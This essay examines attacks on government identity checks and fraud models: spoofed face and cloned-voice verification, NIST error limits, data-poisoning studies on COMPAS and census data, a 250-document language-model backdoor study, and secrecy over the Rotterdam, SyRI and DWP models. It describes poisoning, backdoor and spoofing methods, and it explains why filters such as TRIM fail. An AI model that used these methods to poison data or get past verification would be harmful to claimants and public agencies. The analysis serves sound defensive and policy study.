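The best-known deception of a tax authority's face check began in Shanghai in 2018. Two people bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used manipulated versions of the photographs to get past a government-run identity check, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They issued false invoices through the tax system in the name of a shell company. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the Shanghai authorities announced the pair's prosecution in January 2021. This was an attack on the software, unlike the forged card in West Fargo.

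Accounts of the sum differ. The South China Morning Post values the false invoices at US$76.2 million. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the pair collected $77 million. MITRE (2023), the American non-profit that runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, puts the losses of a foreign tax authority at over $77 million.

The newspaper's description is more plausible. A company that buys a false invoice can use it to reclaim tax that nobody paid, so the state normally loses only a fraction of the invoice's value. If buyers could reclaim 13 per cent, for example, the state would lose about $9.9 million on invoices worth $76.2 million. An agency that used the invoice total to justify a stricter check would then overstate the benefit nearly eightfold.

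Beyond the prosecutions, it is unclear what the tax authority changed, whether honest taxpayers then had more trouble with the check, or what happened to the people whose details the pair had bought. If the pair registered the shell company under one of these people's names, official records would have shown an innocent person running a company that issued false invoices.

### Unemployment claims in California

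Between October 2020 and December 2021, one person used stolen identities and forged driving licences to file at least 180 false claims with California's Employment Development Department (EDD). The claimant got past ID.me's automated check, according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, which reproduces the ATLAS record. EDD approved dozens of the claims and paid at least $3.4 million. *Bypassing ID.me AI identity verification*, an online case study, reports that a court later sentenced the claimant to nearly seven years for wire fraud and aggravated identity theft.

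Some of that money may have been paid without a face check. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a news site about computer crime, reports that ID.me began working with California in December 2020, two months after the first of these claims. Face matching may also have worked correctly on some of the claims that were checked. If a forged licence carries the holder's own photograph, the two faces match, and only an inspection of the document can reveal the fraud.

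Face checks also fail to catch people who lend their own identity to a fraudster. Blake Hall, ID.me's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that fraudsters promised people a cut of any benefits claimed in their names and instructed them to tell any police who came that someone had stolen their identity. This hurts real victims of identity theft because they give the same explanation.

Soon after ID.me started in California, attackers tried to take its service offline by flooding it with traffic. When an availability attack like this succeeds, honest claimants cannot complete the check.

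California kept using ID.me. California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment Report 2023* (2023) describes other controls, including comparing claims with prison records and looking for several claims from one address. In August 2025 the department began adding identity checks from another company, Socure. California EDD's *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026) says the aim is to reduce "unnecessary friction" and let staff focus on claims that need closer review.

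To tell whether honest claimants are better off, an auditor would have to count how many failed each check, how long they waited and how many payments they missed. No auditor appears to have published those figures for ID.me in California. Figures for stolen money are much easier to find in the public record than figures for delayed payments, so it is hard to judge whether the department has balanced preventing fraud with paying honest claimants on time.

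### A cloned voice in Australia

Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, lets callers prove their identity by speaking. The system compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, a numerical description of a person's vocal sound and rhythm. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported that voice checks had 3.8 million users at Centrelink and 7.1 million at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) in 2023.

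In March 2023 a Guardian Australia journalist tested Centrelink's voice check by using a computer-generated copy of his voice to get into his own account. He also needed his customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. No money went missing. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that some details were not public, including the number of attempts, so the test shows that the check could fail but not how often it would.

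Hank Jongen of Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method", according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*. He added that staff applied extra tests when they noticed something unusual about how a customer used the system. Those tests would help against a cloned voice only if staff noticed some other warning sign.

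Services Australia was still offering the service in November 2026. Its *Create your voiceprint* page describes the service as optional and says the system can tell when someone is using a recording or pretending to be the customer. The agency's website claimed in 2023 that the system could detect whether a voice was live, but the journalist got through anyway. Its engineers may have improved the system since then, but the repeated assurance is not evidence of that, as published results from independent tests with cloned voices would be.

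According to Services Australia's *When you call*, customers can no longer use the six-digit Centrelink PIN to confirm their identity or to get into phone self-service. The agency says this reduces the risk of someone else getting access. iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics* reported that Centrelink planned to keep the PIN when it introduced voice checks, and that an official estimated about 1 per cent of customers cannot authenticate on a typical voice system. One per cent of 3.8 million is 38,000 people. They can still speak to an officer and answer security questions, but they have lost a quick option that did not depend on their voice. At the tax office, people who decline a voiceprint must answer a series of questions every time they call, according to the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026).

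In the documented thefts from Centrelink customers, thieves used stolen personal details to link a real person's records to a false account on myGov, the government's online portal. There is no public record of thieves using cloned voices against these customers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Keeping myGov Secure*, published in August 2024, investigated weaknesses in the controls against false linking and an apparent lack of coordination between Centrelink and Medicare in helping victims. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the thieves claimed payments and loans in the victims' names and redirected their pensions. Some victims could not claim help such as the Child Care Subsidy until investigations ended.

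Services Australia later added controls on changes to bank details and other sensitive information, and said it had completed three of the Ombudsman's four recommendations (Services Australia's *Keeping people's information secure*). These controls have an advantage over a stricter voice threshold because they affect people who change where their money goes, which most callers seldom do. The honest majority can therefore report their income or ask a question without an extra check.

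The agency can also lock a customer's online access, apps and phone self-service after suspected identity theft. The customer must phone or visit a service centre to arrange this, according to Services Australia's *How to protect against scams and identity theft*. For someone who lives far from a centre, the lock protects the account but removes the easiest ways to use it.

### Official limits and measured performance

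NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in July 2025, set out how online US government services should establish who someone is. They include numerical limits for some automated checks but not for others.

| Automated check | Fraudulent attempts it may accept | Honest attempts it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one face or other biometric comparison | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Detection of masks, photographs and other spoofs | Fewer than 7 in 100 | No limit given |
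| Inspection of a physical identity document | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Detection of forged or altered media | No limit given | No limit given |

The limit for spoofs is 700 times looser than the limit for false matches between strangers. If each attempt independently had a 7 per cent chance of success, a thief who tried ten times would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a system that catches a crude mask once will probably catch it again. Even so, an advertised false match rate of one in 10,000 is little guide to how well a service resists a determined impostor.

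The document check could also exclude far more honest people than the face comparison. If applicants must pass both checks, both error rates are at their limits and the errors are independent, 10.9 per cent of honest applicants will fail at least one check, or about 1.09 million out of 10 million. Raising the face comparison's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent would add 180,000, but most of the rejections would still come from the document check.

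Errors can affect some groups more than others. NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone and allows a group's error rate to be at most 25 per cent higher than the overall rate. If 1 per cent of people overall are wrongly rejected, the rate for a group defined by sex, age or skin tone could be up to 1.25 per cent.

The revised guidelines also cover injection attacks, in which someone inserts forged pictures or video between the camera and the software that examines them. NIST warns that every type of remote identity check is vulnerable to some form of injection attack, including a live video call with a trained employee. Checking that a live person is present provides some protection, but not enough for every case. Services must therefore look for signs that the pictures or video did not come from a real camera, and for traces of forgery. They should also have people review the software's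 decisions, because an automated detector can reject an honest person's video by mistake.

Claimants may not be able to find out how well a service detects forged media. Services must publish test results for their biometric comparisons. They must also measure how many known forgeries their detectors miss, but they only have to give those figures to agencies that use the service, and only on request.

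There is little public data on how well current detectors work. In December 2025 ATLAS added an experiment by iProov, a company that sells face verification. Its staff used forged video to pass checks for a live person and complete an identity check under a false identity, according to *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025). The experiment took place in a test environment, so it is not evidence of a crime, and iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such checks need improvement. A detection rate also cannot be calculated from one successful attack.

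CEN 18099, a European benchmark for testing products against injected video, could make products easier to compare if suppliers published their results. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* recommends that buyers ask for such evidence, though the article relies partly on iProov. Buyers should also ask which forgeries the tester used. In separate NIST tests on blended passport photographs, detection dropped sharply on images from an unfamiliar program, which suggests that a good score on known forgeries may not last.

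### Fraud losses and another way in

Agencies have good reason to use these checks. One person used stolen identities to take at least $3.4 million from California, and ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in half a year. Having no check would also leave honest people exposed, since the thieves in Australia took pensions that people relied on.

In testimony to the US House Ways and Means Committee, Taylor (2024) said that states such as Arizona and California reported notable decreases in fraud after adopting tools that met NIST's standards. This evidence is relevant but does not isolate the effect of the tools, because states usually change several things at once during a wave of fraud, and claims fell as the pandemic eased. The data on fraud were also poor. Taylor cites the Labor Department's Inspector General, who found that 60 per cent of states did not complete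 the required reports on fraudulent payments early in the pandemic.

The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers, argues that claimants should be able to prove their identity offline, for example by mailing documents or visiting an office. According to NELP's *ID Verification*, researchers at Georgetown University found in late 2022 that 27 state agencies required unemployment claimants to take active steps to prove their identity. In those states, a person who fails the check and has no other way to prove their identity can lose benefits without anyone deciding that they are ineligible.

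A good second route can matter more than the threshold. In the example with 10 million claimants, suppose the stricter check rejects 300,000 honest people, but a second route clears 95 per cent of them. That would leave 15,000 locked out, compared with 100,000 under the more lenient check with no second route.

NIST requires services to have a complaints process that applicants can easily find and use. It recommends, but does not require, that services offer more than one way to verify identity and provide "trusted referees", trained staff who can help people the usual process fails, such as homeless or disabled people and victims of identity theft. If a search of a service's own records suggests that an applicant already has an account under another name, a person must review the result before the service can refuse to enrol them. NIST does not guarantee this review to applicants who fail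 a one-to-one comparison.

If a service offers an alternative to face or voice checks, thieves may choose it because it is easier. The service can deter them by making the alternative slow or expensive to abuse on a large scale. For instance, it can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source and ask the applicant to enter the code online. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to mass fraud, because a thief with hundreds of stolen identities would need access to hundreds of letterboxes. It works less well against a relative or housemate who can open the post, so a claimant who fears someone at home needs a different option, such as an appointment with an official.

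Posting a code also delays payment to honest claimants, and those with no savings may miss the rent while they wait. An agency could make a small payment in the meantime and hold back the rest until the claimant returns the code. Some of these payments would go to thieves, but the agency could limit that loss by capping each one. It has no similar way to limit the harm to a claimant who receives nothing for three weeks.

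## Poisoned data and risk scores

Someone who poisons a model alters the records it learns from, perhaps months before it makes a decision, whereas a thief who fools a face check must show the camera something at the moment of decision. The poisoner never has to deal with the people affected or even know who they are.

### Twenty false records in one district

Suppose a benefit office has records of 200 past claims from one district, and investigators marked 20 of them as fraud, a rate of 10 per cent. In this simplified example, the office uses a district's fraud rate as the score for every claim from that district and investigates any claim that scores above 15 per cent. A corrupt official then adds 20 invented claims, all marked as fraud:

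(20 + 20) / (200 + 20) = 18.2 per cent

When the office next updates its scores, it starts investigating everyone in the district, including a woman who moved there last week and appears in none of the records. Her own file contains no errors, so she cannot lower her score by correcting it.

Twelve invented claims would have been enough, since 32 in 212 is 15.1 per cent. The official could instead have relabelled 11 existing claims as fraud. If the office holds 100,000 claims nationally, 5,000 of them marked as fraud, the 20 false records raise the national rate from 5 to 5.02 per cent. A manager who watches only that figure would see nothing unusual.

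Real models combine many features, so the false records might push only some of the residents over the threshold.

### Experiments on groups

Much of the research on poisoning and discrimination uses data related to COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people from Broward County, Florida, including their criminal history, race and sex, and whether police rearrested them within two years. Researchers train their own models on these records and do not attack COMPAS itself, so their experiments show only what poisoning could do to a model of this kind.

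Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to make a model discriminate without losing much accuracy. They based the attack on a ratio called disparate impact:

D = share of the disadvantaged group who get the favourable prediction / share of the advantaged group who get it

Under a US guideline for employers, the ratio should be at least 0.8. Suppose a model rates 60 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 70 per cent of the advantaged group as low risk, a ratio of 0.86. If an attack changes those shares to 54 and 74 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.73. If the groups are equal in size, the overall share of low-risk ratings falls only from 65 to 64 per cent.

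The attacker starts with a genuine record, reverses its outcome and adds it to the training data. Software then finds the small change to the record's features that would most widen the gap between the groups, makes that change and retrains the model. It repeats these steps until the gap stops growing. The attacker needs full access to the model and its data for this. In a second version, the attacker develops the poisoned records using a substitute model trained on similar records.

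Both versions of the attack made the model less fair and affected its accuracy less. The model wrongly gave the unfavourable prediction to more of the disadvantaged group and the favourable one to more of the advantaged group. The paper gives the direction of these changes but not their size, because Solans and colleagues left out the chart of error rates to save space. The attack, designed against logistic regression, also worked well on some other types of model but had less effect on decision trees.

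Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, compared men and women in the COMPAS data, a credit dataset and a drug-use dataset. In their simpler method, the anchoring attack, the attacker picks a genuine record and adds false ones with the same features and sex but the opposite outcome. Suppose the data contain five people from the disadvantaged group with matching histories, none of whom was rearrested. Adding six false copies marked "rearrested" would raise the apparent rearrest rate for people like them from zero to 55 per cent (six in eleven).

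Their other method, the influence attack, searches for the false records that maximise

prediction error + λ × average of (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the mean of zᵢ. The distance dᵢ measures how far the person falls on the favourable side of the model's dividing line. The average in the formula is zero if both groups have the same mean distance, and it grows as the model favours the advantaged group more. The attacker uses λ to set the balance between causing bias and causing errors of any kind.

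The influence attack widened the gap between the sexes more than any other method tested. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy did so very well but had little effect on fairness, as Solans and colleagues had also found. An office that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss an attack on fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues charted the gaps between the sexes instead of each sex's error rates, so their results do not show how much those rates changed.

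Training a model to treat groups equally may make it easier to poison. In tests on the COMPAS data, *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) found that models became less robust to poisoning as their error rates had to match more closely across groups. A likely reason is that this requirement gives a small group's records, including any false ones, more influence over the model.

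In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) targeted much smaller groups and tried to leave everyone else's results unchanged. One of their models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They added records that resembled members of the chosen group but had the wrong label. With two false records for each genuine one, accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent, so the model's error rate for them nearly tripled. In similar attacks on other groups in this data, accuracy for people outside the targeted group fell by only about 1.4 percentage points.

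The researchers also attacked a model that predicted a person's sex from a photograph. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100 to 60 per cent, whereas an attack on white people aged 30 to 45 reduced accuracy for that group by 15.2 percentage points. The researchers used race and age to choose the false examples, but the model received only the pixels. Removing race from a model's inputs therefore does not stop someone from poisoning it against a racial group.

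*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability to poisoning varied widely across many groups in the same census data, even with stronger attacks. An agency that tests a few groups therefore learns little about the others.

| Experiment | Data | False records added | What the attacker could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues | COMPAS data on 6,167 people | Varied; the version with less access became erratic above about 20% | Everything, or only similar records |
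| Mehrabi and colleagues | COMPAS, credit and drug-use data | For example, one for every ten genuine records, or one for each | The genuine training data and, for the influence attack, the model |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Census data, photographs and film reviews | Up to two for each genuine record in the chosen group | Similar records and the type of model |

Attacks on small groups seem the more realistic threat to a public office. Adding one false record for every ten in the COMPAS data would mean inventing about 600 defendants. The census groups had between 10 and 100 records each, so even two false records for each genuine one meant adding at most about 200.

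All these attackers could also choose the outcome written on each false record. In a benefit office, an investigator decides the outcome, so the attack is easier for insiders than for outsiders. But an outsider could file 20 crude false claims with addresses in the district and let the investigators catch them. The district's residents would then come under suspicion even though every fraud label was correct.

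### Backdoors and the 250 documents

A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains its trigger, such as the sunglasses in the face recognition example, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. In a benefit office, an attacker who could edit someone else's file might add an odd reference code as the trigger, causing the model to flag that person for fraud.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded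 if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. At that share, poisoning the largest models would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

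The district example suggests why clean text gives so little protection. Genuine claims from the district dilute the false ones, but no genuine document contains an invented trigger, so nothing in the clean text contradicts the 250 poisoned documents. This can be only part of the explanation, because the researchers tested a second kind of backdoor and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

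A public office is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues tested this by adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to make the trigger work. A tax authority that adapted a model on its own files therefore could not rely on the size of its archive to protect the model.

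The researchers studied only a few simple behaviours. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they did not carry out an attack from start to finish. Anthropic says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Making a model slant its summaries against one side in a court case would probably be harder than making it write gibberish.

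### False records without an attack on the model

None of these studies reports that anyone has deliberately poisoned a live court, police or benefits model. The real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware scanner. An attack on a government model could have gone unnoticed, though, because a false record can look exactly like a true one and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

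False official records that police created for other reasons are much better documented. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) studied predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. It examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such systems while under government investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting systems.

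In a survey, more than a hundred retired senior New York police officers said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the statistics. Richardson and colleagues describe commanders who persuaded victims not to file complaints, and officers who planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. An area looks safer than it is when complaints are missing, and more dangerous when arrests are invented.

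False records can have the same effect on a model as poisoning, even when nobody intends to make the model fail. If investigators under pressure to meet a target had wrongly added the 20 fraud findings in the example, the district's rate would still be 18.2 per cent. Their conduct would not be an adversarial attack, because they only wanted to meet the target. It could do more damage than an attack, though, since many officials working this way for a decade can create far more false records than one intruder.

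Evidence that such records changed actual forecasts is weaker. Richardson and colleagues found that Chicago had put tainted data directly into its system. In New Orleans they found an extremely high risk that this had happened or could happen, and they could not properly assess Maricopa County, Arizona, because the authorities had disclosed too little. According to GlobalSpec's *Study*, a trade-press summary, Chicago's system identified essentially the same demographic group that the US Justice Department had found to be the target of biased policing. Biased records would be expected to produce this overlap, but proving that they did would require comparing Chicago's forecasts with forecasts based on reliable records.

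False records can also lead to more false records. Suppose the benefit office investigates all 200 new claims from the district the following year. If the investigators find only the 20 real frauds, the recorded fraud rate falls to 60 in 420, or 14.3 per cent, and the district drops below the threshold. But if the district's reputation leads them to wrongly record fraud in another nine claims, 5 per cent of the 180 honest ones, the rate is 69 in 420, or 16.4 per cent, and the office keeps investigating everyone there.

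After a deliberate attack, an office can close the account the attacker used, delete the false entries and retrain the model on a copy of the data from before the attack. It must also deal with the decisions it has already made. If the data was instead corrupted by years of police misconduct, there may be no clean copy to go back to. Court settlements mainly reform police practices. Richardson and colleagues found that these settlements give little or no attention to the old data, which can continue to shape forecasts after the reforms.

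Experts disagree about whether anyone can repair such data. Jeffrey Brantingham, a predictive policing researcher quoted in the article, argues for working hard to detect and correct the biases instead of rejecting police data outright. Richardson and colleagues reply that several kinds of manipulation can affect the same records, making it extremely difficult to separate good data from bad. It is easier to correct an overall rate than an individual's record. If auditors reinvestigated a random 20 of the district's 40 fraud findings and overturned half, the office could estimate that about ten of the other 20 were also false, but it would not know which people to clear.

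### Provenance, filtering and robust training

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who entered or changed it, and when. It would work well against the corrupt official, because an auditor could see that one account had added 20 fraud cases from the same district in a week. It would not help with planted drugs, because the record of which officer made the false report would be accurate. It also would not expose the outsider who filed crude claims and let investigators catch them. The developer of a language model trained on billions of words from the internet may know which website a page came from but not whether to trust its author.

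Filtering removes suspicious examples before the final training. Jagielski and colleagues tried two filters designed to find backdoors, each on one photograph model and one film-review model. The table shows the share of all records, genuine and false, that each filter removed. The last two columns give the targeted group's loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Filter and data | False records found | All records removed | Loss before filtering | Loss after filtering |
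|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, photographs | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Spectral signatures, photographs | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Activation clustering, film reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Spectral signatures, film reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Even the filter that found every false photograph hardly helped the targeted group, because it also removed a lot of genuine data. Attackers can also design records to pass a filter. Mehrabi and colleagues kept their false records within an anomaly detector's limits, and the attacks still made the models less fair. Filters might catch the gibberish in the 250-document experiment more easily, but Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a chosen response to a prompt, even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

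Robust training tries to limit the influence of bad examples while the model learns. One method, TRIM, trains a model, drops the records that fit it worst and trains again. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of false records to remove, which a real office would not know. TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy in the most damaged group of faces, but the loss in another group grew from 24 to 26 points.

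TRIM can fail when false records outnumber genuine ones in a group. In a small demonstration, the researchers added 30 false records to a group of 20 genuine ones. The model fitted the false majority, so the genuine records looked like errors and TRIM removed them. A public office using TRIM could delete the accurate records of a minority and keep the false ones.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods cannot resist these attacks by calculation alone. If a method decides separately for each of k groups in a dataset of n records, an attacker needs at most n/k false records to have a better-than-even chance of changing the model, because the smallest group has at most n/k genuine records and the attacker can match them one for one. With 10,000 records in 100 groups, 100 false records are enough. The proof does not cover every kind of model, or cases where people supply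 information from outside the training data.

The researchers suggest a separate set of carefully checked cases as one such source. In the district example, investigators could check 200 randomly chosen claims without using the model's score. They would expect to find about 20 frauds if the true rate were 10 per cent and about 36 if it were 18.2 per cent. With only 50 claims, the expected numbers would be five and nine, which are too close to distinguish reliably. At 200 claims per district, an office with 300 districts would need 60,000 checks.

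It would take less work to compare each district's rate with last year's and investigate any sudden rise before updating the model. This would catch the jump from 10 to 18.2 per cent, but not misconduct that has been present since the records began. Investigators would have to find that by reopening a sample of old cases and looking for evidence that did not come from the official who made the original finding.

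## Welfare fraud models kept secret for fear of gaming

A welfare office that worries about attacks on its fraud model may keep the model secret, even from the people it scores. Those people then cannot tell whether their scores were reasonable, which harms them even if nobody ever attacks the model. Few outsiders have seen inside a welfare fraud model, but Rotterdam let journalists examine one.

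### Inside Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by predicted risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had home visits, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests and published their findings in 2023.

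As Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Each of its 500 decision trees put a person's record through up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female, and produced a number. The software combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

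To isolate the effect of one attribute, the journalists made two copies of the city's training records, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell within the range of the top 10 per cent of scores in the original records. The last column of the table is a judgment about what an honest recipient could do.

| Attribute changed | Effect on the score | Could a recipient change it to get a lower score? |
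|---|---|---|
| Age | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest | No |
| Sex | Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to count as high-risk | No |
| Knowledge of Dutch | People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to count as high-risk as people with good Dutch | Only by learning Dutch |
| Having one child | High-risk share about 9 per cent above average | No |

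Attributes had larger effects in combination. When the journalists gave every record the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent counted as high-risk, over five times the share when they used the characteristics of a single Dutch man.

These tests do not show that the model was wrong about mothers or migrants. The city withheld the results of past investigations, so Braun and colleagues could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. There was still reason to distrust the scores, because age mattered more than any other input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

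The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 per cent better than random selection, and random checks had found violations in about 21 per cent of cases. If both figures applied to the people the city investigated, about 315 in every 1,000 had broken a rule and 685 had not. A random list of 1,000 people would have included about 790 who had not broken a rule.

Those 685 could not easily have challenged their selection. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. The city later accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests.

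### What people do when they know the rule

Officials who want to keep a model secret usually argue that people will change their answers once they know what it rewards. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues turned this concern into a mathematical problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The authority announces a rule, and each person then chooses which features to present. Someone with true features x presents the version x′ that maximises

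value of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x to x′

Suppose a benefit office approves everyone who scores at least 60 on an eligibility scale. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 2, so applicants will add up to five points to be approved. Everyone with a true score between 55 and 60 therefore raises it to 60, and the office approves some people whose true scores are too low to qualify.

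The office can respond by raising the cut-off to 65. If everyone can change their score at the same cost, this works perfectly, because only people with a true score of at least 60 find it worthwhile to reach 65. But a woman with a true score of 62 now has to spend 6 to get what she was already entitled to. If she cannot change her answers, or refuses because she considers it dishonest, the office turns her down.

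*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this harm as a rule's social burden, the average cost that qualified people must incur to be approved. Suppose 4,000 qualified people have true scores spread evenly between 60 and 100. A cut-off of 60 imposes no burden, but raising it to 65 leaves 500 of them short by an average of 2.5 points. If each point costs 2 to gain, those 500 incur an average cost of 5, and the burden across all 4,000 is 0.625.

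The burden can be much heavier for some groups. If each point costs 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the applicants cannot afford an adviser, the burden doubles to 1.25. Those with true scores below 62.5 would have to spend more than approval is worth, so they give up, and the office refuses 250 qualified people because it was protecting itself against others. Milli and her co-authors showed that making a rule more resistant to gaming generally increases the burden on qualified people.

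In this example every change to a score is gaming, because the person's true eligibility stays the same. In other cases, people change their scores by making real improvements. If a model gave higher risk scores to people who reported income changes late, and the office disclosed this, many would report on time. The office would lose a warning sign but get the information it wanted. A recipient in Rotterdam who passed a Dutch exam would also have made a real improvement, but her Dutch is weak evidence of whether she declares her income.

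An office can tell gaming from improvement only if it knows whether a feature causes the outcome or is merely correlated with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires causal inference. A model trained only to find patterns in old cases does not show which features are causes.

People can still respond to a secret rule by guessing at it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, studied people who infer the rule from the results of others they know, and found that an authority can make more mistakes when it hides the rule than when it publishes it. In the example, if the woman with a score of 62 believes the cut-off is still 60, she does nothing and the office refuses her, a mistake that an applicant with a well-informed adviser would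 avoid.

### Secrecy before the courts

The Dutch government used this argument about changed behaviour to defend SyRI, a system that linked records from tax, benefit and other agencies to find possible fraud. According to the State, SyRI's risk model assigned points for each warning sign, with more for rarer ones, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts reviewed the hits before submitting a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

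The Dutch government refused to show even the judges SyRI's fraud model or its risk indicators, because citizens could then change their behavior. It said that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges replied in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) that they could not assess this claim without verifiable information. They also could not tell whether the system avoided discrimination, which was a serious concern because the government had used it only in areas it considered problem districts.

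The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life and therefore had no binding effect. It accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and did not say that the State must publish everything, but it objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to make up for it. Confidential inspection by an independent expert might be one such safeguard, though the court did not prescribe any. The government did not appeal.

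British claimants have had less success. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances are early payments to people waiting for their first regular payment. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked DWP for the data-protection assessments of its anti-fraud machine-learning tools. The department refused, saying the details would help criminals understand its systems. It released redacted copies in 2023 and further passages during a hearing in 2024.

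In March 2026, the First-tier Tribunal upheld the remaining redactions in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*. It reasoned that criminals avoid whatever they know officials are watching and can piece together details that seem harmless separately. The tribunal criticised DWP's public privacy notice as inadequate, but found that most of the hidden text did not concern bias or automated decisions. It weighed the public interest as it stood in May 2022, so the ruling does not settle what DWP should publish now.

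The public evidence that secrecy had prevented fraud was thin. DWP gave the tribunal reports of two criminal gangs, but nobody suggested that either gang had used knowledge of how DWP processed data. One gang had used fake documents to make false claims totalling £53.9 million, and when DWP rejected a claim, the gang tried again until it succeeded. A DWP witness did not know whether criminals had exchanged unpublished details of DWP's systems, because another team dealt with that. The tribunal also heard evidence in private, which may have been stronger.

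DWP has also withheld information that seems much less useful to a fraudster. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that the department withheld its bias test for the advances model, citing a risk that fraudsters would benefit. The department then published results of this kind in July 2025, which suggests it no longer considered the risk too great.

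DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, was worth publishing because it found that the model referred non-UK nationals to officials more often than UK nationals, although their requests were no more likely to be rejected after referral. The model also made more referrals for some age groups than for the comparison group, but a smaller share of them proved correct. DWP promised to retrain the model but maintained that there was minimal concern about discrimination. It could not test for race or disability because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the relevant questions.

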